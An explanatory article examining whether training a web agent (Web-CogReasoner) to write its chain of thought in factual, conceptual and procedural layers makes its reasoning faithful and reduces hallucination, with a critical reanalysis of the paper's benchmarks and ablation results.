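# Does splitting an AI agent's reasoning into factual, conceptual and procedural steps make it more faithful and less prone to hallucination?

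## What is being claimed, and what do "faithful" and "hallucinated" mean?

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. A chain of thought is the reasoning such a model writes out before its answer or action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical model writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to find that this side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Writing the steps down often improves the answer. People can also read the steps, and much of the interest in the technique comes from the hope that they show how the model reached its answer.

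An AI agent is a model connected to something it can act on, such as a web browser or a company's files. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's usual parts. Perception turns the current state of the environment into input for the model, memory keeps a record of earlier steps, and reasoning uses both to reach a decision. The resulting action changes the environment, which the agent then observes again. A web agent, for example, receives a screenshot of a page, a text list of its buttons, links and fields, or both, and replies with a command such as "click element 95". A model that takes both images and text is called multimodal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that reasoning systems with a chain of thought are mainstream and that AI companies have focused more on agents.

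Most agents that write a chain of thought do so in no set order. In *Web-CogReasoner*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent to write its chain of thought in three layers. The factual layer covers what is on the page, such as its buttons and text. The conceptual layer covers what those things are for and how they relate, and the procedural layer covers the steps that will accomplish the task. They call this a "knowledge-driven chain of thought", though "layered chain of thought" is plainer. It is one kind of structured chain of thought, in which the model writes its reasoning in prescribed fields or steps. Structured chains of thought belong to a wider family, intermediate structures, which includes checklists, search queries and labelled fields that a model fills in before it answers.

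One of their examples is a task to find a gaming desktop on Amazon with Windows 11 Home and a 1 TB disk. The base model, without their training, kept pressing the search button. The trained agent identified the sidebar as a set of filters, matched the request to a link labeled "1 TB", and clicked it.

Guo and colleagues write that each reasoning stage in this agent's chain of thought is "explicitly grounded in a layer" of their knowledge framework. The project's summary of *Web-CogReasoner* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, makes a stronger claim, that each step is "transparently grounded in a specific knowledge type" and that this ensures both interpretability and robust generalization.

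The meaning of the claim depends heavily on the word "grounded". A sentence can belong to a knowledge type without being true. "The page has a Submit button" counts as a factual step under the scheme whether or not the page has one. Read strictly, the claim is only that the chain of thought is sorted into knowledge types. The more attractive readings, that the steps are based on the page and determine what the agent clicks, need separate evidence. So does the idea that the agent invents less. Guo and colleagues at least suggest this when they describe the base model as prone to hallucinate impossible actions and factual training as what ties the agent's thinking to the page.

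Many other papers do the same. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and estimated that 217 of them make a central claim that depends on the written reasoning being a true account of how the model works. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did. A language model classified the papers, so the counts are rough.

### Where the types of knowledge come from

The types come from education. Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted universities to save labour by sharing exam questions that measured the same learning objective, and his group published a scheme for classifying objectives in 1956. David Krathwohl, Lorin Anderson and others revised it in 2001, and Krathwohl's 2002 overview, *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, describes the changes. The original had six categories in one sequence, and the lowest, Knowledge, combined subject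 matter with the act of recalling it. The revision gave knowledge and mental processes separate dimensions. In an objective such as "remember the law of supply and demand", the noun phrase names the knowledge and the verb names the mental process.

The knowledge dimension has four types:

- factual knowledge, the basic elements of a subject, such as its terms and specific details;
- conceptual knowledge, the relationships among those elements within a larger structure;
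- procedural knowledge, how to do something, including the criteria for when to use which method;
- metacognitive knowledge, knowledge about cognition in general and about one's own.

The process dimension has six levels, in order: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. Any of the four types of knowledge can be paired with any process, which makes a grid of 24 cells. Iowa State University's *Bloom’s Revised Taxonomy Model (text-only)* gives a sample objective for each cell. In one of Krathwohl's examples, a teacher asks students to remember the parts of Britain's colonial tax acts, which is factual knowledge under "remember". She then asks them to write a persuasive editorial about those acts in the voice of a colonist, which also places factual knowledge under "create".

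The three-layer scheme keeps the first three types, roughly as the taxonomy defines them, and drops the metacognitive one. (The text of *Web-CogReasoner* refers to four types but lists only three.) Instead of using the grid, Guo and colleagues pair factual knowledge with Memorizing, conceptual knowledge with Understanding and procedural knowledge with Exploring, which is not a process in the revised taxonomy. They also treat the knowledge types as a hierarchy in which each builds on the one below, whereas Krathwohl applies the hierarchy to the processes and describes it as less strict than before.

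These liberties may be harmless in a training curriculum, but omitting the metacognitive type seems a real loss when the aim is to reduce hallucination. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies all four types to AI systems. Its examples of metacognitive knowledge are knowing which approach suits a given situation and how far a given piece of knowledge can be trusted. An agent with a metacognitive layer would use it to write that the list of filters may continue below the visible part of the page, or that it is guessing what an icon does. A three-layer agent can still write such remarks, but no layer requires them. The taxonomy itself is not evidence for or against the claim, because it classifies what teachers want students to learn and doesn't address which sentences cause an action.

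### Support, use and accuracy

A step is grounded, in the useful sense, if the evidence the model had, such as the page, an image or a document, supports it. The stated reasoning is faithful if it determined the answer or action. The result is accurate if the click was the right one for the task.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "faithful". In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model reads a text that dates Google's founding to 2001 but answers 1998, which is correct but "unfaithful" to the text. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that earlier work on citations used "answer faithfulness" to mean support by the cited document. Both usages concern whether the answer is grounded in a text and leave open what caused the model to give it.

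The causal sense has a fairly exact form. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write P for the prompt (everything the model receives), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning the influence runs from P through C to A, with no shortcut from P straight to A. They ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: the uncertainty about the answer given the reasoning, H(A | C), is low. Someone who saw only the reasoning could predict the answer.
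- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. For a reader who knows the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so that changing C changes A.

Necessity cannot be established by reading a transcript. Testing it requires editing the stated reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as it should. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the same distinction, since a chain whose steps all agree with one another may still be an explanation after the fact. A faithful explanation doesn't have to be logically sound, either. Barez and colleagues list soundness among the marks of faithfulness but do not strictly require it, because a model can itself reason badly, and an accurate record of that reasoning is still faithful.

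*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts only false claims as hallucinations, measured against a stated reference such as a web page. In its example, an agent is told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click a Submit button, it is hallucinating, because its output implies something false about the page. An agent that reads the page correctly but picks a poor action has made a planning error instead. Older research on summarization also counted statements that the source did not support, even true ones. A broad definition covers both: a hallucination is a stated fact, or an action based on one, that the evidence or the world does not support. The two narrower definitions rarely differ on what a web page contains, but they can differ when an agent supplies a fact from memory,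 such as a laptop's weight.

Aghzal and colleagues measured how often this happens with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites. They gave it a list of the actions available on each page, and 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it attempted were not on the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car-sales site CarMax, for example, the model tried to type into a search box that was not on the list. The invented element was often a "Search" or "Explore" control that matched the step the model was attempting. Larger current models should do better, so the figure illustrates the problem but is not an estimate of how common it is now.

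Suppose the agent writes "Element 95 in the sidebar reads 1 TB" before it clicks the Amazon filter. Suppose also that this is true on some pages, while on others element 95 reads "16 GB", a filter for memory. An experimenter changes "1 TB" to "16 GB" in the agent's written step, leaves the page unchanged, and watches whether the agent still clicks.

| Case | What element 95 really reads | What the agent does after the edit |
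|---|---|---|
| Supported and used | 1 TB | Stops clicking it |
| Supported but unused | 1 TB | Clicks it anyway |
| Unsupported but used | 16 GB | Stops clicking it |
| Unsupported and unused | 16 GB | Clicks it anyway |

Supported and used is what everybody wants. (One edit shows only that the step mattered. Something else that the agent never mentioned may have mattered as well.)

The unsupported but used step is a hallucination, but it is also faithful as far as the edit can show. The agent clicked the wrong filter because of its false step, so a reader can find the cause of the error by comparing that step with the page. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) report what looks like such a case in *MIRAGE-Bench*. An agent had to send several colleagues messages about their passwords. It tried to switch from its chat with Mike to its chat with Mark, but the switch failed and the screen still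 showed Mike. The agent carried on as if it had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Nobody edited the agent's reasoning to prove the cause, but the action makes little sense without the false assumption.

A reasoning step can be supported by the page even if the agent didn't use it to choose its action. Such a step is true and passes a check against the page, but it misleads the reader about why the agent clicked. Aghzal and colleagues found one way an agent can bypass the evidence on the page. In half of the valid steps they examined, the agent had already used the same element earlier, and in those steps it could recover its choice from its action history even when they scrambled the list of available actions. An agent that repeats an old click this way could still describe the page correctly. Wallat and colleagues describe the same problem with citations. Suppose a model answers that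 Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The output would look the same whether the model relied on the document or answered from memory and then found a document that agreed. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were added after the fact in this way.

The triangle example from Barez and colleagues shows a step that is both unsupported and unused. The model calculates the third side as 16 cm, then continues with the correct 13 cm without mentioning the change. The false step remains in the written reasoning, but the right answer did not come from it.

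Accuracy is separate from both faithfulness and hallucination. An agent can read "1 TB" correctly, act on it, and still be wrong because the link filters external drives. Two studies support this distinction. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association, across datasets and models, between how unfaithful a chain of thought was and whether its answer was correct. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers against the models they started from. Eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no reliable change in after-the-fact citation. In the twelfth, the trained agent's rate was 3 percentage points higher.

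### What evidence could test

The claim for layered reasoning therefore breaks into four, and each needs a different kind of experiment.

1. The agent performs better because of the layers. Success rates show whether it performs better. The "because" calls for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to measure what it contributed.
2. The steps determine the actions. This takes interventions like the edit to element 95, layer by layer, since an agent might use its procedural layer and ignore the factual one.
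3. A reader can check the steps. This is traceability, the ability to find the evidence for a given step and compare the two. It is easy for "element 95 reads 1 TB" and harder for "these links narrow the results", which no single spot on the page confirms.
4. Fewer of the steps are false. Someone has to count the false statements in layered reasoning and in ordinary reasoning, preferably from the same model on the same pages.

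Guo and colleagues measured the first. They came closest to measuring the fourth with separate questions about page elements, but these score what the agent can recognize when asked, not the reasoning it writes while acting. Improving one part can even worsen another, because an agent that follows its stated steps more strictly will also follow the false ones more strictly.

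## How does an agent reason in factual, conceptual and procedural layers?

Guo and colleagues released their paper in August 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their agent, which shares the paper's name, receives a screenshot of the current web page and the page's accessibility tree at each step. It writes a layered chain of thought and then one action, which a separate program carries out in the browser. It repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of steps.

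Browsers build an accessibility tree for software such as screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. The tree is a nested text list of the elements on a page. Each entry gives an element's role (button, link, checkbox), its name ("Search"), sometimes a description, and its state, such as whether a box is checked or a menu is open. It also has an ID number, which the agent uses to specify what to click. These trees get long. *Region4Web* (2026) includes an online shop page with 343 entries, and its search form alone has a search box, a link to an advanced search and a disabled button. The tree gives exact names and states that are hard to read from an image, and the screenshot adds what the text leaves out, such as pictures and layout.

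The agent's chain of thought follows a template with six headings. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with a search for an Apple Store near ZIP code 90028.

- **Factual layer:** "What is on the page?" The agent notes the search bar, with its role, its name and its current state.
- **Conceptual layer:** "What does this element mean?" The search bar lets a user enter a location, and the list of stores will update afterwards.
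- **Procedural layer:** "How should the task be accomplished?" The agent plans to enter 90028 and then review the updated list. If the results are missing, it will click "Complete store list" instead.

The agent then chooses one of nine actions. It can click, double-click, type, scroll, go back, go forward, wait, restart the task, or stop and submit an answer. Here it would type the ZIP code. It does not carry out the rest of the plan at this step, and it writes new reasoning once the next page has loaded.

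Parts of this layered reasoning are common among web agents. *WebCoT* (2025) prompts its agent only for "brief thoughts" and an action, but *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prompts its agent to list the elements that matter for the task, plan a sequence of actions, and choose the single best one. The second prompt already amounts to a factual and a procedural layer. Guo and colleagues add the conceptual layer, and they train the model on each kind of knowledge instead of relying on a prompt.

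The factual and conceptual layers share the template's first two headings, Webpage Layout Description and Key Element Analysis, and the paper's figure uses colors to distinguish them. Someone reading the agent's output would therefore have to decide, sentence by sentence, whether the text under those headings is fact or interpretation. The procedural layer has the other four headings: Task Recap, Task Decomposition, Step-by-Step Reasoning and Final Action Summary.

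The factual layer also can't come entirely before the other two. On a page with 343 elements, the agent can describe only a few, and which ones are "key" depends on the task. An agent that singles out a "1 TB" link has already connected it to the user's request, although that connection is supposed to appear under later headings. A factual layer can also omit an element that would have changed the plan, even if every sentence in it is true.

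### The training examples

Guo and colleagues built a training set of about 170,000 examples from existing datasets and 14 websites, including Amazon, GitHub and Airbnb. About 81,000 examples teach factual knowledge, 62,000 conceptual and 27,000 procedural. To collect the website data, they wrote a program that clicked every element it could find, in up to six rounds. It saved screenshots of each element before the click, while the pointer hovered over it, and after the click, along with metadata such as the element's code and position.

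Seven of the twelve tasks account for 158,000 of the examples.

| Knowledge type | What the model has to do | Examples | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Give the role and name of a marked element | 37,000 | Page metadata |
| Factual | Describe how the page will change after a click | 24,000 | Qwen-VL-72B |
| Factual | Predict which page a click leads to | 18,000 | Recorded navigation |
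| Conceptual | Describe an element's appearance, location and function | 40,000 | Qwen-VL-72B, at least for the function |
| Conceptual | Caption pages and images, and answer questions about them | 15,000 | An existing dataset, MultiUI |
| Procedural | Choose the element that carries out an instruction | 17,000 | MultiUI |
| Procedural | Complete a task over several steps, sometimes with popups in the way | 7,000 | Recorded browsing sessions, with layered reasoning added |

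The role and name labels are the most reliable. Guo and colleagues take an element's role from the page's code if it is stated there, and otherwise infer it from the type of HTML tag. They take the name from the element's accessibility label or, if there is none, from its visible text. During training, the model has to give both from only a screenshot with the element in a red box. In use, the agent also receives the accessibility tree, which lists roles and names, so it can fill much of its factual layer by copying. The training may still help it match an entry in the tree with the element on the screen.

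For the page-change task, the reference answers come from Qwen-VL-72B, a larger multimodal model. About 30% of the "factual" examples are therefore one model's description of a page, which could contain hallucinations. However, the larger model had an easier task than the model being trained. It was given screenshots from both before and after the click, so it only had to describe the change that the smaller model has to predict.

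Qwen-VL-72B also inferred what each element was for and rated its own confidence. Guo and colleagues excluded a prediction from evaluation if its rating stayed below 0.5 after three retries. This removes cases the larger model was unsure about, but not mistakes it was confident in. The conceptual examples seem more prone to such mistakes than the factual ones, since an element's function often isn't stated in the page's code.

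The dataset and the template also separate facts from concepts differently. The dataset counts predicting what a click will do as factual knowledge, while the agent's written reasoning puts the same kind of prediction (the list of stores will update) in the conceptual layer. This matters for checking the reasoning, because a reader can confirm from the current page that a button exists but not what pressing it will do.

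The procedural tasks come closest to what the agent does in use. In the single-step task, the model sees a page with several marked elements and an instruction such as "Log into the system", and has to pick the right element. For a separate task on closing popups, Guo and colleagues pasted 51 popup designs, such as login forms and alerts, onto screenshots of real pages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways to close each one. Since any correct method will do, they made a separate reference answer from every non-empty combination of methods, so a popup with three methods has seven (2³ − 1) reference answers.

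They then inserted popups into some of the browsing sessions, so that the agent has to close the popup before it can continue. The sessions come from OpenWebVoyager, an earlier web agent. This popup task is the only one of the twelve whose description mentions layered reasoning, and its 7,000 examples make up about 4% of the training set. Most of the other examples teach the model to recognize, describe or predict something about a page, rather than to reason in layers while it acts.

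### Training one knowledge type at a time

The starting point is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a multimodal model with about 7 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues train it by imitation, first on the factual examples, then on the conceptual ones and finally on the procedural ones. In imitation learning a model receives an input x together with a reference output y, and training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make that output more probable. The usual quantity to minimize is

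L(θ) = −Σᵢ log π_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where yᵢ is the i-th token (a word or word fragment) of the reference output and π_θ is the probability the model gives it. For a role-and-name example, y might be just "button, Submit". For a browsing step, y is the whole layered chain of thought followed by the recorded action.

The paper illustrates the stages with the task of adding a laptop under $1,000 to a shopping cart. The base model decides to search for a laptop but clicks "Categories". After factual training, the agent correctly identifies the search bar as element 25 and the search button as element 28. It types "laptop" but then gets stuck because it has not connected the button with the search bar. After conceptual training, it makes that connection and reaches the results page, though it may still struggle to apply a price filter. After procedural training, it writes a five-step plan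 from the search to the "Add to Cart" button.

Guo and colleagues introduce the base model's thought with "might be", so these passages are probably illustrations rather than logs. Either way, the final plan gives ID numbers for a maximum-price field (57) and an "Add to Cart" button (83), both of which come after the search. IDs belong to the page the agent is currently viewing, so an agent that wrote this plan before searching would have no evidence for either number and would have hallucinated them, by the definition used here. The passage may condense several steps into one, but it still shows how a tidy procedural layer can contain details that the factual layer could not have supplied.

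### The gaming desktop, sentence by sentence

The Amazon example, in which the base model kept pressing search and the trained agent clicked the "1 TB" filter, better shows what a reader could check. Guo and colleagues summarize the trained agent's reasoning but don't print it. The sentences below follow that summary and the template, but their exact wording and the element number are reconstructed.

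| Sentence | Layer | Can a reader check it against the page? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a sidebar next to the search results. | Factual | Yes, in the screenshot |
| Element 95 is a link named "1 TB". | Factual | Yes, in the accessibility tree |
| The sidebar is a set of filters. | Conceptual | Partly, from its headings and layout |
| Clicking "1 TB" will leave only computers with a 1 TB disk. | Conceptual | Not until the next page loads |
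| The user wants a gaming desktop with Windows 11 Home and a 1 TB disk. | Procedural | No, but the task confirms it |
| The next step is to apply the disk filter. | Procedural | No, this is a judgment about what to do |
| Click element 95. | Procedural | Only that the element exists and is clickable |

The sentence about element 95 is the easiest to verify. A short program could check it, since the tree is text and every entry has a number. The design Guo and colleagues describe has no such check, so the agent would proceed the same way if entry 95 read "16 GB".

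By their account, however, the trained agent succeeded because it understood what the sidebar was for. The important sentence is therefore a conceptual one, and the page supports it only indirectly. A reader can look for a heading above the link that mentions disk size, or notice that the neighboring links read "512 GB" and "2 TB". That is decent evidence, but a person or another model has to interpret it. The layers still help because, if the filter turned out to apply to something else, the reader would know which assumption to check first.

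The comparison with the base model is hard to interpret because the trained agent writes layered reasoning but was also trained on 40,000 descriptions of what web elements look like and do. It might click the right filter because it wrote that the sidebar contains filters, or because it learned to recognize filters in training, in which case it could click the right one just as well without writing anything.

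### What connects the layers to the click

Guo and colleagues write that their design reduces ungrounded output because each reasoning step traces back to factual evidence, semantic inference or procedural logic. Their own formula for how the agent chooses an action shows what this leaves open:

(hₜ, aₜ) = π_θ(· | K, I, Q, o₁, h₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the reasoning the agent writes at step t, and aₜ is the action. I is the standing instructions, Q is the user's task, and each o is an observation consisting of a screenshot and a tree. K is the internal knowledge the agent acquires in training, so it appears to be stored in the model's parameters rather than in a database where a reader could look up the source of a statement.

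The model writes its reasoning before its action. If cₜ stands for everything to the right of the bar, the probability of the pair therefore splits into two factors:

π_θ(hₜ, aₜ | cₜ) = π_θ(hₜ | cₜ) · π_θ(aₜ | cₜ, hₜ)

In the second factor, the action can depend on the reasoning hₜ, but it can also depend directly on cₜ, which includes the page, the task and all the earlier actions. This direct dependence is the shortcut from prompt to answer that faithful reasoning is supposed to lack. A designer could close it by, for instance, hiding the page once the agent has written its layers, so that the action has to come from them. The published design doesn't do this or anything else that would force the action to depend on the layers.

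Training by imitation doesn't prevent the shortcut either. In a good training example, the page, the written reasoning and the recorded action all agree. The model can learn to predict "click 95" from the sentence about the filter, from the filter itself, or from both, and the loss is equally low in each case. Distinguishing these possibilities would require examples in which the reasoning and the page conflict, and Guo and colleagues describe none. If the reference descriptions are accurate, imitating them should make the agent's own descriptions more accurate. That would be useful because the steps would be better supported, but it wouldn't show whether the agent uses them.

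The browsing examples raise a further doubt because the OpenWebVoyager sessions already existed when Guo and colleagues added layered reasoning to them, so the layers did not produce the recorded clicks. Guo and colleagues do not say who or what wrote the added reasoning. If the writer could see the recorded click, the model learned from explanations written to fit it. A model can still come to rely on such reasoning when it writes its own, but learning to imitate the examples does not guarantee that it will.

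The agent's action probably still depends to some extent on its written reasoning. The template ends with a Final Action Summary, and a model that has just written "click the 1 TB filter" will probably click it. Changing "1 TB" to "16 GB" in the summary would probably change the click. It is less clear whether the summary depends on the factual and conceptual sentences above it, because the model can also see the page while it writes the summary. To find out whether the factual layer matters, an experimenter would have to make the same change in that layer, let the model rewrite the sections that follow, and check whether the model still chooses element 95 in the new summary.

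## Did the layered agent do better, and was the layering the reason?

Guo and colleagues did not edit the agent's reasoning in this way, but measured how well it answered questions about web pages and how often it completed tasks on live websites. They then removed parts of the training, and finally the layered chain of thought, to see what each contributed. The system dates from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced the two commercial models they compared it with, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

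### Scores against other models

| Test | Base model | Layered agent | Another open agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-CogBench | 69.8 | 84.4 | 46.4 (UI-TARS) | 80.2 |
| VisualWebBench | 76.0 | 86.3 | 86.0 (UI-TARS) | 86.6 |
| WebVoyager | 2.2% | 30.2% | 26.2% (OpenWebVoyager-Max) | 54.9% |
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 1.0% | 17.0% | 20.5% (OpenWebVoyager-Max) | 37.5% |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 1.0% | 10.1% | 11.7% (OpenWebVoyager-Max) | 25.5% |

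The first two tests ask questions about screenshots. In the other three rows the agent has to complete tasks on live websites.

The layered agent's best result is on Web-CogBench, which is also the least convincing test. Guo and colleagues built it from a subset of the same dataset that supplied the training examples. Even if no test question appeared in training, the agent had practiced the same kinds of question and answer format. The largest gain over the base model, from 53.2 to 91.4, is on naming an element's role and label, a task with 37,000 training examples. This task is scored with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. A model that has learned the expected wording therefore has an advantage over one that identifies the element equally well but describes it differently.

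The overall score is also a plain average of eight tasks, so a task with 32 questions counts as much as one with 249. On the 32-question task, which asks which element leads to a given page, the layered agent scored 87.5 and Gemini scored 84.4, a difference of one question. Models graded the open-ended answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues report that different judges were within one point of each other at least 96% of the time. That is a lenient standard, since two judges picking scores at random would meet it 52% of the time.

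VisualWebBench is better evidence that the training helped, because other researchers made it and it covers 139 websites. The layered agent scored about 10 points higher than its base model on it. But UI-TARS, an agent of similar size that Guo and colleagues describe as mapping screenshots directly to actions, did about as well. They argue that its poor score on Web-CogBench shows that good perception isn't enough for reasoning, but an unfamiliar question format seems a more likely explanation than an inability to reason. In their own results, UI-TARS averaged 89.7 on VisualWebBench's reasoning questions. It scored 91.8 on the questions about predicting the result of an action, but only 33.9 on Web-CogBench's task of choosing a single action.

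The live tests matter more for an agent, and a gain of a few points on Web-CogBench is a poor guide to how it will do on them. The base model chose the right single action 90.3% of the time on Web-CogBench. If it were as accurate at each step and its errors were independent, it would finish about 60% of five-step tasks, but it finished only 2.2% of the WebVoyager tasks. It may have failed to keep to the required action format, or live pages may be much harder than Web-CogBench's examples.

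On WebVoyager, the layered agent averaged 30.2% success across 14 sites with roughly 43 tasks each, or about 181 successes in 600 tasks, against 157 for OpenWebVoyager-Max. If the two sets of results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 percentage points. The layered agent is probably better on these sites, but its lead could be due to chance.

The layered agent's lead over the simpler version of OpenWebVoyager, which learned only by imitation and completed 18.1% of the tasks, is too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the layering was the reason. The two agents were trained differently, and they probably also started from different base models, because OpenWebVoyager was published in 2024, before Qwen2.5-VL existed.

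On Mind2Web, the layered agent scored below OpenWebVoyager-Max. Guo and colleagues call the comparison unfair because OpenWebVoyager-Max's developers collected extra examples and retrained it on sites where it made many errors. The objection is reasonable, particularly for familiar sites. The gaps are also small. On new tasks, the percentages correspond to 19 successes against 23 out of about 112, a difference well within chance.

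The result still fits poorly with the paper's abstract, which describes structured knowledge as "decisive" for generalizing to unseen tasks. The layered agent scores higher than its strongest open rival on the familiar WebVoyager sites, but not on new tasks or new websites. It clearly beats the simpler OpenWebVoyager on new tasks, by 17.0% to 6.3%. On new websites, the published figures are 10.1% for the layered agent and 6.6% for OpenWebVoyager, but the 6.6% cannot be right as printed, because it is an overall success rate and is higher than the rates for all three categories that make it up (3.0%, 5.8% and 4.7%).

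Guo and colleagues also report that the layered agent took an average of 4.73 steps to complete a WebVoyager task, compared with 5.07 for OpenWebVoyager-Max and 6.68 for Gemini. They present this as evidence of efficiency, but the average includes only successful tasks. An agent that fails most of the long tasks will have a low average even if it wastes steps on the short ones.

By 2026, agents built on open models could do considerably better without any of this training. *WebChallenger* reports 51.0% on Online-Mind2Web with downloadable models that its developers did not fine-tune. The tasks probably differ from those in the table above, so the scores aren't directly comparable. No one seems to have independently replicated the layered agent yet.

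### Removing one type of knowledge

Guo and colleagues trained versions of the agent on every combination of the three types of knowledge and tested them on Web-CogBench to find out what each type contributed. The benchmark groups its tasks under three abilities: Memorizing (identifying elements and predicting where they lead), Understanding (describing elements and pages), and Exploring (inferring the user's goal, closing popups and choosing the next action).

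| Training examples | Memorizing | Understanding | Exploring | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.6 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 69.8 |
| Factual | 85.5 | 64.2 | 60.1 | 72.1 |
| Conceptual | 59.9 | 68.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Procedural | 52.8 | 46.4 | 78.0 | 60.7 |
| Factual and conceptual | 88.1 | 75.5 | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Factual and procedural | 85.1 | 53.5 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Conceptual and procedural | 64.9 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 72.3 |
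| All three | 90.8 | 74.1 | 85.0 | 84.4 |

Factual training alone lowered the Exploring score from 77.9 to 60.1. The model had learned to name buttons but had become worse at choosing which one to press. Training on a narrow set of tasks often does this, because it overwrites some of what the model could do before. Conceptual training raised the score only to 65.8. The paper credits procedural training with the 19.2-point gain from there to 85.0, but about 12 of those points restore what the first two stages had lost. The finished agent scores 7.1 points above the base model.

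Guo and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a hierarchy in which procedural skill cannot work well without factual knowledge. The simplest pattern in the table is that models do well on what they practiced. On Memorizing, every version with factual training scores at least 85, and the other trained versions all score below 65. On Exploring, every version with procedural training scores at least 78, and the other trained versions all score below 66.

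The results also show some sign of a hierarchy, but the effect is much smaller. Adding factual examples to procedural ones raises the Exploring score from 78.0 to 82.3. Adding conceptual examples instead raises it to 81.4, so factual knowledge doesn't seem to be a special prerequisite on this test.

The case for factual training is stronger on live websites. In an ablation on part of WebVoyager, success rose from 13.14% with procedural training alone to 23.47% with factual training added, a gain that chance would not easily explain. However, the factual examples also increased the training set from about 27,000 examples to 108,000, so the agent may have improved because it gained factual knowledge or because it had much more practice with web pages of any kind. Training a version on 81,000 extra examples of mixed types would help distinguish these explanations.

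Guo and colleagues compared training in stages with training on all the tasks mixed together. They report that models trained in stages kept exploring over multiple rounds. This comparison tests the order of the training examples. Neither it nor the Web-CogBench ablation tests whether writing its reasoning in layers, apart from what it has learned, makes an agent act better.

### Removing the layered reasoning

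In the most relevant experiment, Guo and colleagues kept all three types of training but removed the layered chain of thought. They report that the agent's success rate on WebVoyager fell from 42.9% to 25.35%. They conclude that the layered reasoning is a "crucial activator" that lets the agent apply its knowledge.

The two percentages are not comparable. The 42.9% is the plain average of the four sites in the table, and the same average without layered reasoning is 30.2%. (By coincidence, this is also the full agent's score over all 14 sites.) The like-for-like gap is therefore about 12.7 points. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of successful tasks:

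| Site | Without layered reasoning | With layered reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 of 41 (19.5%) | 13 of 41 (31.7%) |
| Cambridge Dictionary | 22 of 43 (51.2%) | 24 of 43 (55.8%) |
| Coursera | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | 23 of 42 (54.8%) |
| GitHub | 10 of 42 (23.8%) | 12 of 41 (29.3%) |
| Average of the four | 30.2% | 42.9% |

The lower figure of 25.35% probably includes a fifth site. It equals 54 successes out of 213 tasks, and the overall figures for the three other reduced versions of the agent also match whole numbers out of 213. The four sites account for 168 of those tasks, and the remaining 45 match the number of tasks on Allrecipes, a recipe site that appears in the main results but not in this ablation. If so, the two averages cover different sets of sites. On the same five sites, the full agent would score 84 out of 212, or 39.6%, which still leaves a substantial gap of about 14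 points.

Sampling error makes the size of that difference quite uncertain. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A rate of 30% measured on 43 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 10. A gap on a single site therefore has to reach roughly 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only Coursera's does. The 95% interval for the gap is about 2 to 23 points over all four sites and about 5 to 23 over the five sites.

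Of the 21 additional successes, 12 also came from Coursera. The gap on the other three sites is 7.5 points, which could be due to chance. Layered reasoning may be particularly useful for searching a course catalog, or something else about Coursera may have differed between the two runs.

The second possibility is worth taking seriously because the two versions may have run at different times. The scores with layered reasoning are identical to those in the main results, while the other rows use different rounding and count 42 GitHub tasks instead of 41. Guo and colleagues say they included this analysis to address "specific inquiries", so they may well have run the reduced versions later. Live websites change their layouts and sometimes block automated visitors. The intervals above don't account for this or for differences between training runs.

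Even so, removing the layered reasoning probably did hurt the agent, and seems to have erased its lead over OpenWebVoyager-Max. On the same four sites, the full agent averages 42.9%, OpenWebVoyager-Max 33.5%, and the agent without layered reasoning 30.2%. The agent's extra training examples alone were apparently not enough to put it ahead.

### What "without" leaves unclear

The ablation shows that something in the layered chain of thought was useful. We can't tell whether the layers caused the gain without knowing what the agent wrote in their place, which the paper's description of the ablation doesn't include. The code might settle the question. The abstract describes it as open source, but the reproducibility statement mentions only a future release of code and trained models.

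Guo and colleagues may have told the finished agent to give an action immediately. That would be a harsh test, because the agent had learned from examples in which the reasoning came first, and some of the drop could come from asking it to work in an unfamiliar way. Or they may have trained a new agent on the same browsing sessions with the reasoning deleted. That would be a fairer test, but it would compare layered reasoning with no reasoning at all.

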